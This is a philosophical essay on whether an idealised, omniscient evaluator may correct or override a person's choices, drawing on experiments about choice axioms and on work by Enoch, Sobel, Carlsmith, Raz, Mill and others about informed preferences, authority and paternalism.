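People are more willing to revise when they see a conflict among their own choices. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments. Some questions presented the same risks in different ways, for example in one step or in two. A half chance of a half chance of a prize is a quarter chance of it, so the answers should have matched. When they didn't, the researchers pointed this out and let the students reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with every axiom except one, which involved comparisons with something that might have happened but hadn't.

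In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) also found out beforehand which axioms people wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, saw a series of rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. For each rule, they said whether they would rather have it determine their choice or choose for themselves. Six of the rules were axioms, such as transitivity and independence, and six others were their opposites. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C. About 85% of participants accepted a typical axiom, and about 10% accepted a typical opposite.

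They then chose between real lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the axioms with them. Accepting an axiom made no difference to how often they broke it. Finally, whenever a participant's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, a screen showed them both. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. The researchers later ran a shorter version online with 500 people, which focused on the independence axiom and its opposite. The table shows what people did about each conflict, leaving out a few less common responses:

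| Rule that the choices broke | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six axioms, in the laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Six opposites, in the laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

When people's choices in the laboratory conflicted with an axiom, they were more than three times as likely to change the choices as to drop the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, but they don't claim that all are. In the second row, people changed sensible choices to fit a silly rule in a fifth of cases, so some of the 47% may also have been simply following a rule.

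The online results are weaker. Online participants treated independence and its opposite almost identically, which suggests that many of them hadn't understood the rules. Those who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If revising always meant seeing one's mistake, we would expect the careful thinkers to do more of it.

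How often people changed their choices also varied by axiom. In the laboratory, they did so in 79% of conflicts with an axiom that requires making the same choice each time, 66% of conflicts with transitivity, and 34% of conflicts with independence. People may have rejected independence more often, or they may have found it harder to follow because it involves mixing one lottery with another.

### When they don't

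Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design had made the axioms look too good. Next to a silly rule, almost any sensible one is attractive, and only people who had accepted an axiom got the chance to revise. They left out the silly rules, let everybody revise everything, and chose lotteries for which people might have a reason to break the axioms. One pair looked like this:

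| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two lotteries each have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, and Lottery 2 has a 58% chance. An axiom called stochastic dominance therefore requires everyone to choose Lottery 1. But anyone who chooses it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and finding out that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might sensibly choose Lottery 2.

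Herweg and colleagues' main analysis covered 237 people in Bonn and four axioms. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and changing her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted one of these descriptions were intentional. The share was about 45% for stochastic dominance, 73% for transitivity and 91% for branch independence, which resembles the sure-thing principle. When the researchers counted only people who had accepted the axiom at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, each share fell by about 30 percentage points. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from which people they counted.

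"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. A participant who rejected an axiom at the start, broke it, and then left her choices unchanged would count as breaking it intentionally, even if she was only tired. Nielsen and Rehbeck found signs of fatigue in their experiment, where people left 31% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 40% at the last, although that difference could be chance. Herweg and colleagues point out that people changed their minds about the axiom in 29% of the intentional cases, compared with 3% of the mistakes. That is good evidence that people gave thought to those 29%, but it doesn't show whether they did in the other 71%.

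How often people violated stochastic dominance depended heavily on how the lotteries were displayed. About half of the participants violated it at least once when the display showed which prizes from the two lotteries went together. When Herweg and colleagues gave another 112 people a plain list of each lottery's prizes and probabilities, nobody did. The list made it easier to see that Lottery 1 was better, which suggests that the violations had been mistakes. But the list also didn't show what the other lottery would have paid, which removed any reason to worry about regret, so the earlier participants may instead have been trying to avoid regret.

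An evaluator can still learn a lot from such experiments. If Maya sees two of her choices side by side and changes one, she has found a mistake by her own standards, and the evaluator didn't have to guess what those standards were. But it has to assume that her second thoughts are better than her first, as Benjamin's and Nielsen's teams explicitly do. That assumption is more plausible if she understood the conflict, couldn't tell which answer the evaluator wanted, and gives the same answer a week later.

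If she doesn't change anything, the evaluator should find out why before it treats her choice as a preference. She may be bored, she may not have followed the explanation, or she may care about something the axiom leaves out, such as regret. If we count "€0 when I could have had €30" as a worse outcome than "€0", choosing Lottery 2 no longer breaks the axiom. But an evaluator can't accept every such redescription, because then no choice would ever be a mistake and it would again be treating Maya as perfectly rational. It has to find out whether she cares about the difference. In the canteen, she might say that she would rather have fruit wherever it is, and that she only gives in to the cake when she's hungry. Or she might say that she enjoys being tempted by whatever looks good that day, in which case moving the cake to the back wouldn't correct a mistake.

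## Whose verdict has authority

Suppose the evaluator asks Maya all these questions and reaches one clear answer, that she should take the plain flat. She has listened to a recording of the bar and agrees that she sleeps badly in noise, but she still wants the sunny flat. The evaluator may be right about which flat would be better for her, but that does not settle whether it may sign the lease on her behalf, since people are free to make many choices that turn out badly for them.

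### The argument for deferring

The case for deferring has three premises:

1. A person's present attitudes can be mistaken by standards she already accepts.
2. An idealised evaluator applies those same standards without making the mistakes.
3. If two judges apply the same standards and only one of them makes mistakes, the other's verdict settles what the person has reason to want.

It follows that when Maya and the evaluator disagree, she should defer.

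The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has treated a view of this kind as his best guess about ethics, gives several examples that support the first premise. Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a robot without feelings. Giovanni believes that it's wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it's fine to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't.

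All three could reasonably come to say they had been wrong, but the second premise is much safer for Alfred than for the others. The evaluator only needs to know what Doggo is to correct Alfred, but to correct Giovanni it has to work out which of his three beliefs he would give up, and that might depend on which case he thought about most recently. Harriet has one desire about her colleague and another about herself, and Carlsmith asks why the desire about herself should take priority. Most of us would favour it because cruelty is bad. But suppose Harriet's parents had taught her to be ashamed of ambition, so that she wished she didn't want a promotion. It's much less obvious that an evaluator should then ignore her ambition.

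### Why correct attitudes at all

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch attacks idealising. One of his targets is subjectivism about well-being, the view that things are good for a person because of her attitudes towards them. He compares idealising with repairing a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has a reason to replace a watch's weak battery, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and this reason would disappear. Similarly, if a person's attitudes make things good for her, there seems to be no independent fact for them to get wrong, so it's unclear what better information would improve.

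Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. Relying on people's actual desires is true to their starting point but gives absurd results, such as that petrol is good for a man who mistakes it for gin. Relying on idealised desires gives better results, but the natural reason for idealising is that there was already a right answer to find. He thinks idealising merely to get plausible results is ad hoc, since many theories could be adjusted to produce them. People do try to imagine an option more fully before they trust their desire for it, but Enoch thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent facts about value. He allows that subjectivists can escape the dilemma by admitting that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. Several of the best-known subjectivists, including Railton and Lewis, had presented their theories this way.

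In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) offers a justification for idealising that Enoch hadn't considered. He argues that there is an independent fact to get right, which is what the option is like rather than how valuable it is. He compares idealising with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first flavour. They needn't have any idea which flavour she will choose. They make sure she tastes each one as it really is, and her liking decides. By the same reasoning, Maya wanted a quiet sunny flat before she heard about the bar, and no such flat was on offer.

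Sobel also rejects Enoch's assumption that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Enoch thinks only these connect a person to her good in a way that isn't alien to her. But visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and don't feel threatened by the desires they will form on hearing the answer. Counting every actual desire would also include those a person disowns, such as Harriet's. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintains that subjectivists still owe a justification for idealizing.

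Sobel's answer seems right for information about the options, but it doesn't justify every correction philosophers have proposed. Making Maya kinder or more consistent wouldn't give her a more accurate picture of either flat. Sobel accepts that idealising loses this justification when it can't provide an accurate picture, and his own earlier objections suggest that nobody could accurately picture all her possible lives. His defence therefore supports idealising in the case of the two flats, but gives it little support in the case of the convent and the trawler.

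Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. He thinks subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, but not the kind most subjectivists have in mind. His distinction matters here because an evaluator might correct Maya's answers in very different ways. If she says "the flat on the left" but means the one on the right, a correction brings her answer into line with what she already values. If the evaluator gives her years of new experience and reports what she then comes to value, it has replaced her attitudes, which needs a defence like Sobel's.

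### Whether she could care

Rosati thinks an ideal self's verdict may lack authority even if it rests on an accurate picture of the options. As Norlin explains, she holds that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about. Suppose Maya often tells her friends about their faults. Her ideal self would need empathy to understand fully how this makes them feel. If Maya has no empathy, she may not care that her ideal self wants her to be gentler. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie merely because an imaginary version of him is obsessed with it.

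The comparison with chocolate is a little unfair, because Maya's ideal self has noticed something true about her friends that she has missed, while the imaginary chocolate lover only has a different taste. Norlin leaves it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their ideal selves wanted. Some probably would, if only because they had learned that they were missing something.

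Rosati has also proposed a way to connect a person with her informed desires, which Sobel describes in a footnote. It relies on the desires a person would have under conditions that she regards as authoritative when she is sober and aware. Maya might accept that hearing the bar at its real volume and sleeping on the decision is a fair way to make up her mind, but deny that hypnosis is. Her preference would then count if she formed it the first way, but not if she formed it after hypnosis. The actual Maya can therefore reject a procedure, but if she agrees that it is fair, she can't reject its verdict just because she dislikes it.

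Sarch (2010) rejects the requirement behind Rosati's proposal, which he states roughly as the claim that nothing can be good in itself for a person unless she is capable of caring about it. He argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. The requirement's plausibility depends on what "capable" means. A severely depressed woman may be unable to care about her friends for months, yet it seems wrong to conclude that friendship has stopped being good for her. If "capable" means that she could care again after she recovers, the requirement avoids this conclusion, but it also lets an evaluator appeal to attitudes very different from her present ones.

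Rosati's worry still matters for authority even if Sarch is right. If Maya can't see any appeal in what the evaluator recommends, she can follow the recommendation only by trusting the evaluator. She would then need a reason for trust that doesn't depend on sharing the evaluator's point of view.

### Making do with actual desires

If Maya's good depends only on what she actually wants, what her ideal self would want is irrelevant to it. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) gives the simplest form of this view, which is that getting what we want is good in itself for us. Most of its supporters would add that satisfying a stronger desire benefits a person more. The standard objection is that some desires are misinformed. Maya wanted the sunny flat because she didn't know about the bar, and getting it would have been bad for her.

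Heathwood replied in earlier work that satisfying such a desire can be good in one way but bad overall, because it frustrates stronger desires the person actually has. Suppose Maya's desire for a balcony has a strength of 4 and her desire to sleep well has a strength of 7. If a satisfied desire counts as a gain and a frustrated one as a loss, the sunny flat is worth 4 − 7 = −3 to her and the plain one 7 − 4 = 3. This calculation doesn't require imagining a better-informed Maya, because she had both desires when she signed the lease.

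Murphy argues in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that a theory based on actual desires can deal with false beliefs in a principled way, and that we have no reason to discount a desire merely because a false belief caused it. Alfred's case fits this approach easily. He wants Doggo to be happy, but Doggo can't be happy, so Alfred isn't getting what he wants, however pleased he feels.

Say Maya's grandmother wants a vase to stay in the family because she thinks her own grandmother made it. It came from a shop, but she never finds out. The vase stays in the family, which frustrates none of her other desires. On Murphy's view this could be good for her, while an idealiser would say that she wanted it only because she didn't know where the vase came from. One could also say that she really wanted to keep something her own grandmother had made, and that she failed to get it. These two descriptions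 of her desire give different answers about whether it was satisfied, and the theory of actual desires doesn't by itself determine which one an evaluator should use.

Another difficulty is that a person may lack a desire only because she is ignorant. Sobel's example is someone who would love pineapple if he tasted it but has no wish to. Eden Lin, in *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019), suggests judging each possible outcome by the attitudes the person would have in that outcome. If the pineapple eater would enjoy the fruit while eating it, then eating it would be good for him, even if he is no wiser or better informed in general. For the flats, an evaluator would consider how Maya would feel about the bar while living above it. This approach handles both examples, but it helps less if the outcome changes the person's attitudes, as the convent might, or if she would go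 on favouring something only because she never learned the truth about it.

Even if we give up idealised desires, an evaluator could still correct Maya, because it could know better than she does which flat would satisfy her desires. But it would have fewer grounds for correcting her. If she hears about the bar and still prefers the sunny flat, that is evidence that 4 was too low a number for the balcony. To show that she was wrong, the evaluator would have to show that she had underestimated the noise or forgotten something else she wanted, rather than appeal to what a wiser Maya would want.

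### Informed but not ideal

Roberto Fumagalli defends a position between actual and ideal preferences in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*. He considers the fully idealised version untenable, but argues that satisfying people's informed preferences makes them better off. These preferences must rest on accurate information and be reasonably consistent. How much information and consistency they need can vary with the person and the choice. Maya might need only the bar's closing time and a sample of the noise before choosing a flat, but much more information before choosing a treatment.

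This avoids most of the trouble with unimaginable advisors, because the actual Maya could become the informed Maya by next week. It leaves open who decides how much information is enough. Some economists have objected that even "complete information" is inescapably normative, and a flexible standard leaves more to judgement than a fixed one. But we already make such judgements when we decide whether a patient understands an operation well enough to agree to it, and we don't usually consider her agreement meaningless because the threshold is vague.

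Fumagalli claims that satisfying an informed preference is part of what makes a person's life go well. He attributes a rival view to the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson, on which preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, and are reliable evidence only if people are seeking their own benefit and judge it well. An omniscient evaluator would threaten Maya's position more on the rival view, because it could set her preference aside once it had better evidence, as a doctor who has a clear scan no longer needs the patient's guess about where the bone is broken. But if her preference helps to make the flat good for her, the evaluator has to count it however much else it knows.

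### Choosing which judge to heed

Carlsmith argues against ideal advisors by imagining a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world contains vast numbers of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. It can't explain the appeal to him, except to say warily that the result is a bit like happiness, although probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create that world or one in which happy puppies play in the grass. His idealised self tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

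This advisor may have understood something precious, or it may have lost touch with everything Carlsmith cares about. To tell the difference, he would need to know which ways of idealising a person are legitimate, and he finds problems with every answer to that question.

Facts alone don't settle how to trade one value off against another, and the order in which someone learns them may affect her conclusions. Both points are problems for the view that the right procedure gives people all the facts and leaves the rest to them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it could regard it as brainwashing or as a fair argument that she hasn't met yet. She would take the second view after reading it, but she can know this in advance and still not know whether to read it.

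Perhaps each person's present views should determine how to idealise her, but Carlsmith objects that she may be as undecided about this as about anything else. This approach would also treat her views about procedure as infallible while leaving everything else she thinks open to correction. Yet she might endorse a procedure, learn that it would make her stop caring about her family, and sensibly decide that the procedure was flawed.

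Appealing instead to the procedure she would choose if she were idealised is circular, like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would elect. Requiring that the person who comes out of a procedure approve of it doesn't help much, because successful brainwashing would pass that test. There is also no natural point at which to stop idealising. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years, he could still ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

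The problem is less serious if most reasonable procedures lead to similar answers. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, and that even partial agreement would be useful. None of his plausible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. But he thinks even complete agreement wouldn't settle everything, because a person still has to decide how to respond to it. When a friend worried that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self and whatever had produced it.

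Carlsmith also thinks that a person who always defers to an idealised self is left unable to act. Suppose Maya should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it. She is choosing between flats. She should take whichever one she would take in this situation, but in this situation she would try to take the one she should. Her reasoning stays circular unless at some point she decides for herself. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are possible advisors, and that people partly create their values by choosing which ones to heed.

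Taken too far, this would make Maya like Yudkowsky's second calculator, which is correct whatever it displays. Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He accepts that people make mistakes about how to get what they already value, so Alfred can't make Doggo happy just by choosing. He admits that he can't fully explain how a choice can be neither an attempt to meet a standard nor arbitrary. Part of the answer may be that choices affect later ones. Even if nothing made entering the convent the correct choice for Maya, entering it gives her a standard she can fail to meet.

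His conclusion also affects how much Maya should defer to the evaluator. A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that only someone whose values are still unsettled has nothing to lose by deferring. Such a person learns the truth if their ideal selves agree, and if they disagree, no answer is better than another. But if Maya has thought hard about a conviction and would fight for it, deferring could mean giving it up because of a procedure she has little reason to trust. She has more to gain from the evaluator on questions where she already expects further thought to change her mind.

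### Knowing better and having the right to decide

Suppose Maya does have good reason to trust the evaluator on some question. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz proposed a test for when such a judge has legitimate authority. An authority normally passes if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its instructions than by weighing those reasons themselves. It has to base its instructions on those same reasons. People should then let an instruction replace their own weighing, rather than treat it as one more consideration.

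Deferring to a more accurate evaluator can make sense. Say Maya picks the better of two flats 70% of the time, the evaluator picks it 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 32% of cases, and the evaluator is right in about 89% of those. If Maya always follows the evaluator, she gets the better flat 95% of the time. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets it 82.5% of the time. Using her own judgement doesn't improve her chances unless she has a special reason to trust it in a particular case, such as knowing a fact that the evaluator doesn't, which is impossible if the evaluator is omniscient.

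On Raz's account, authority can vary by person and by subject. A government may have authority over most people about which medicines are safe, but not over an expert pharmacologist. An omniscient evaluator would pass his test on many more subjects, including Maya's choice of treatment, where delegating raised her expected utility from 7 to 8.8.

Raz added two conditions that could limit the evaluator's authority. The first is that deciding correctly must matter at least as much as deciding for oneself. Maya might have a happier marriage if the evaluator chose her husband, but many people would rather choose a husband themselves than be assigned the best one. The second is that people must be able to find out whether the authority qualifies. This would be hard for Maya, since an evaluator's reasoning could be as far beyond her as the galaxy-sized Joe's is beyond Carlsmith. Participants in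 Ellis and Huang's experiment had trouble telling which of two far simpler agents would choose better for them. Maya could check the evaluator's record on questions like the bar, where she eventually learns the answer, but being right about noise is weak evidence that it would be right about how she should spend her life.

There is a deeper limit, similar to Enoch's point about the watch. Raz's test compares how well two judges respond to reasons that already apply to a person. If nothing about Maya yet favours the convent over the trawler, the evaluator has no such reasons to respond to better than she can. So the more an evaluator has to create her preferences instead of discovering them, the weaker its claim to authority under this test.

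The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that passing Raz's test isn't enough to give an evaluator authority. It can be wise to follow an expert's instructions even if the expert has no right to give them. If Maya ignores an excellent financial adviser, she may be foolish, but she hasn't wronged the adviser, who can't demand obedience or take over her bank account. This objection seems right. Raz's test establishes when Maya should treat the evaluator's word as final in her own thinking. We would need another argument to show that the evaluator may act against her will.

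### Mill and the objections to paternalism

Paternalism is acting against a person's will for her own good. John Stuart Mill rejected it in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. One of his reasons was that each person cares most about her own well-being and can know her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. This argument fails against an omniscient evaluator, which knows Maya's circumstances better than she does.

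Mill had other reasons that don't depend on who knows more. He thought that people develop judgement, self-control and character only by making choices, and that somebody who lets others plan her life needs no ability except imitation. The evaluator could take this into account and leave Maya some decisions for practice. But Mill also thought that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, not because it is best in itself. If so, an evaluator that arranged her life for her would remove part of what made the result good.

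Mill allowed intervention when a person doesn't know about a danger. If a man is about to step on to a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, the official may pull him back. Mill argued that this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide. Maya resembles the man at the unsafe bridge if she is about to sign the lease without knowing about the bar. Once somebody has told her, ignorance no longer justifies stopping her.

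Joel Feinberg developed this distinction in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism stops people from doing dangerous things only when they aren't acting voluntarily, for example because of ignorance or compulsion. Hard paternalism also overrules fully voluntary choices. Feinberg accepted only the soft kind, and held that an adult's right to run her own life doesn't shrink when she runs it badly. How much soft paternalism permits then depends on how much information a voluntary choice requires. If it required all the information an omniscient evaluator has, nobody would ever choose voluntarily, and soft paternalism would allow the evaluator to overrule everyone.

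In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Seana Shiffrin argues that a paternalist puts her own judgement in place of another person's on a matter that is properly the other person's to control, and that this is disrespectful even if it does no harm. The objection applies even to a more accurate evaluator. If Leo secretly cancelled Maya's lease and was right about the noise, she could be glad of the sleep and still have a complaint against him.

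Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) makes the strongest case on the other side. She argues that people's thinking is so predictably flawed that the state should sometimes force them to serve their own goals, and she would ban cigarettes. A smoker who wants to live to old age but can't stop smoking is failing by her own standards, and leaving her alone may be a poor way to respect her. Many critics reply that governments don't know enough about people's goals to do this well. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* mentions a related charge from the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, that relying on informed preferences leads economists to support unjustified paternalism.

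The objection from ignorance doesn't apply to an omniscient evaluator, so Conly's case for interference would be stronger for such an evaluator than for any government. That case would still be strongest for choices with grave and irreversible results, where the person has a clear goal and would later endorse the interference. Maya's choice of flat has none of these features, because the lease lasts a year, she knows about the noise, and she has said that the balcony is worth it. Also, a theory of what is good for her doesn't require anybody to enforce it. Somebody could accept that her informed preferences determine her good and still hold, with Mill, that she may ignore them.

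### Advising, deciding with consent, and overriding

Even an evaluator that only advises, which seems the safest kind because Maya can always say no, could choose its words to get whatever answer it wanted if it could predict her reactions perfectly. Without lying, it might play her the recording of the bar and leave out the film of the cheerful regulars. Carlsmith considers whether persuasion is suspect when it would have worked whatever its message was. This test identifies hypnosis as suspect, but it also casts doubt on ordinary attachments, since most people would have come to love a different home town if they had grown up there. It also misses the novel that turns altruists into egoists, because the novel works through its content. A more practical safeguard would be for the evaluator to offer Maya both the recording and the film, and to tell her if she would choose differently after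 each.

Advice also helps little when there are too many decisions or too little time. Maya could then authorise the evaluator to decide for her, as she authorised her brother to sign a lease. Her consent gives it a right to decide, which its knowledge alone did not give it. She can limit this right, for example to medical treatment or to purchases under £200, and she can withdraw it. She needs a fair idea of what she is handing over, but she doesn't have to understand the evaluator's reasoning.

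The actual Maya has to consent. An evaluator might argue that her ideal self would agree to its decisions, so it needn't ask her. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to such arguments in general in the 1970s, pointing out that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a weaker kind. If a shop charged Maya for a coat because she would have bought it had she known how warm it was, she would be entitled to her money back, even if the shop was right about what she would have done.

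Consent can include permission to ignore later refusals. Odysseus told his sailors to tie him to the mast and not to untie him when he begged them to. Maya, knowing how easily a balcony tempts her, could tell the evaluator on Sunday to block any lease above a bar. If she changes her mind on Monday because she is standing in the sunshine, the evaluator has her authority to refuse. If she has since learned that the bar is closing down, Sunday's instruction no longer serves its purpose. The case is harder if she has learned nothing new but has calmly come to care more about light. It isn't clear that she had any right on Sunday to bind herself against such a change, so a cautious evaluator would make her wait a week and then let her cancel the instruction.

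Overriding her without any consent needs a stronger justification than the other two, and that justification is easiest to find when she can't decide for herself. If she is unconscious after an accident, somebody has to choose a treatment, and an evaluator that knows her preferences would be a better choice than a stranger. Dementia is more difficult because the person may still have preferences, but different ones from before. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, considers whether to follow the former values of someone in its later stages or her present perspective. We don't ordinarily consult people's former values, but dementia may have weakened her grasp of things that were important to her. Suppose Maya has been a strict vegetarian all her adult life and at 85, with severe dementia, happily asks for the sausages on her neighbour's plate. An omniscient evaluator would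 know exactly how much her principles had meant to her and how much she would enjoy the sausages, but it would still have to decide whether to follow her former values or her present wishes.
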